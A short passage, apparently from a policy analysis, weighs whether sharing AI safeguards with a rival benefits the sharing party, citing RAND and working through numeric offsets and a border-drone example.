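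RAND accepts part of this argument but replies that a lead of even a few months could be valuable, particularly if AI progress speeds up. The sharing rule supports that reply. If the rival would build the same safeguard in two years, sharing it now brings forward both the fall in accidents and the rise in effectiveness. Over those two years, the donor gains 0.6 (0.3 a year) with the 20% offset and loses 2.6 (1.3 a year) with the 80% offset. The prospect that the rival will catch up makes the decision less important, but it doesn't change whether sharing benefits the donor.

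As in the race models, sharing a safeguard does more good when the rival already uses the dangerous system. For example, if a state already flies armed drones along a border, withholding a border monitor doesn't stop the flights and makes an accidental crossing more likely.
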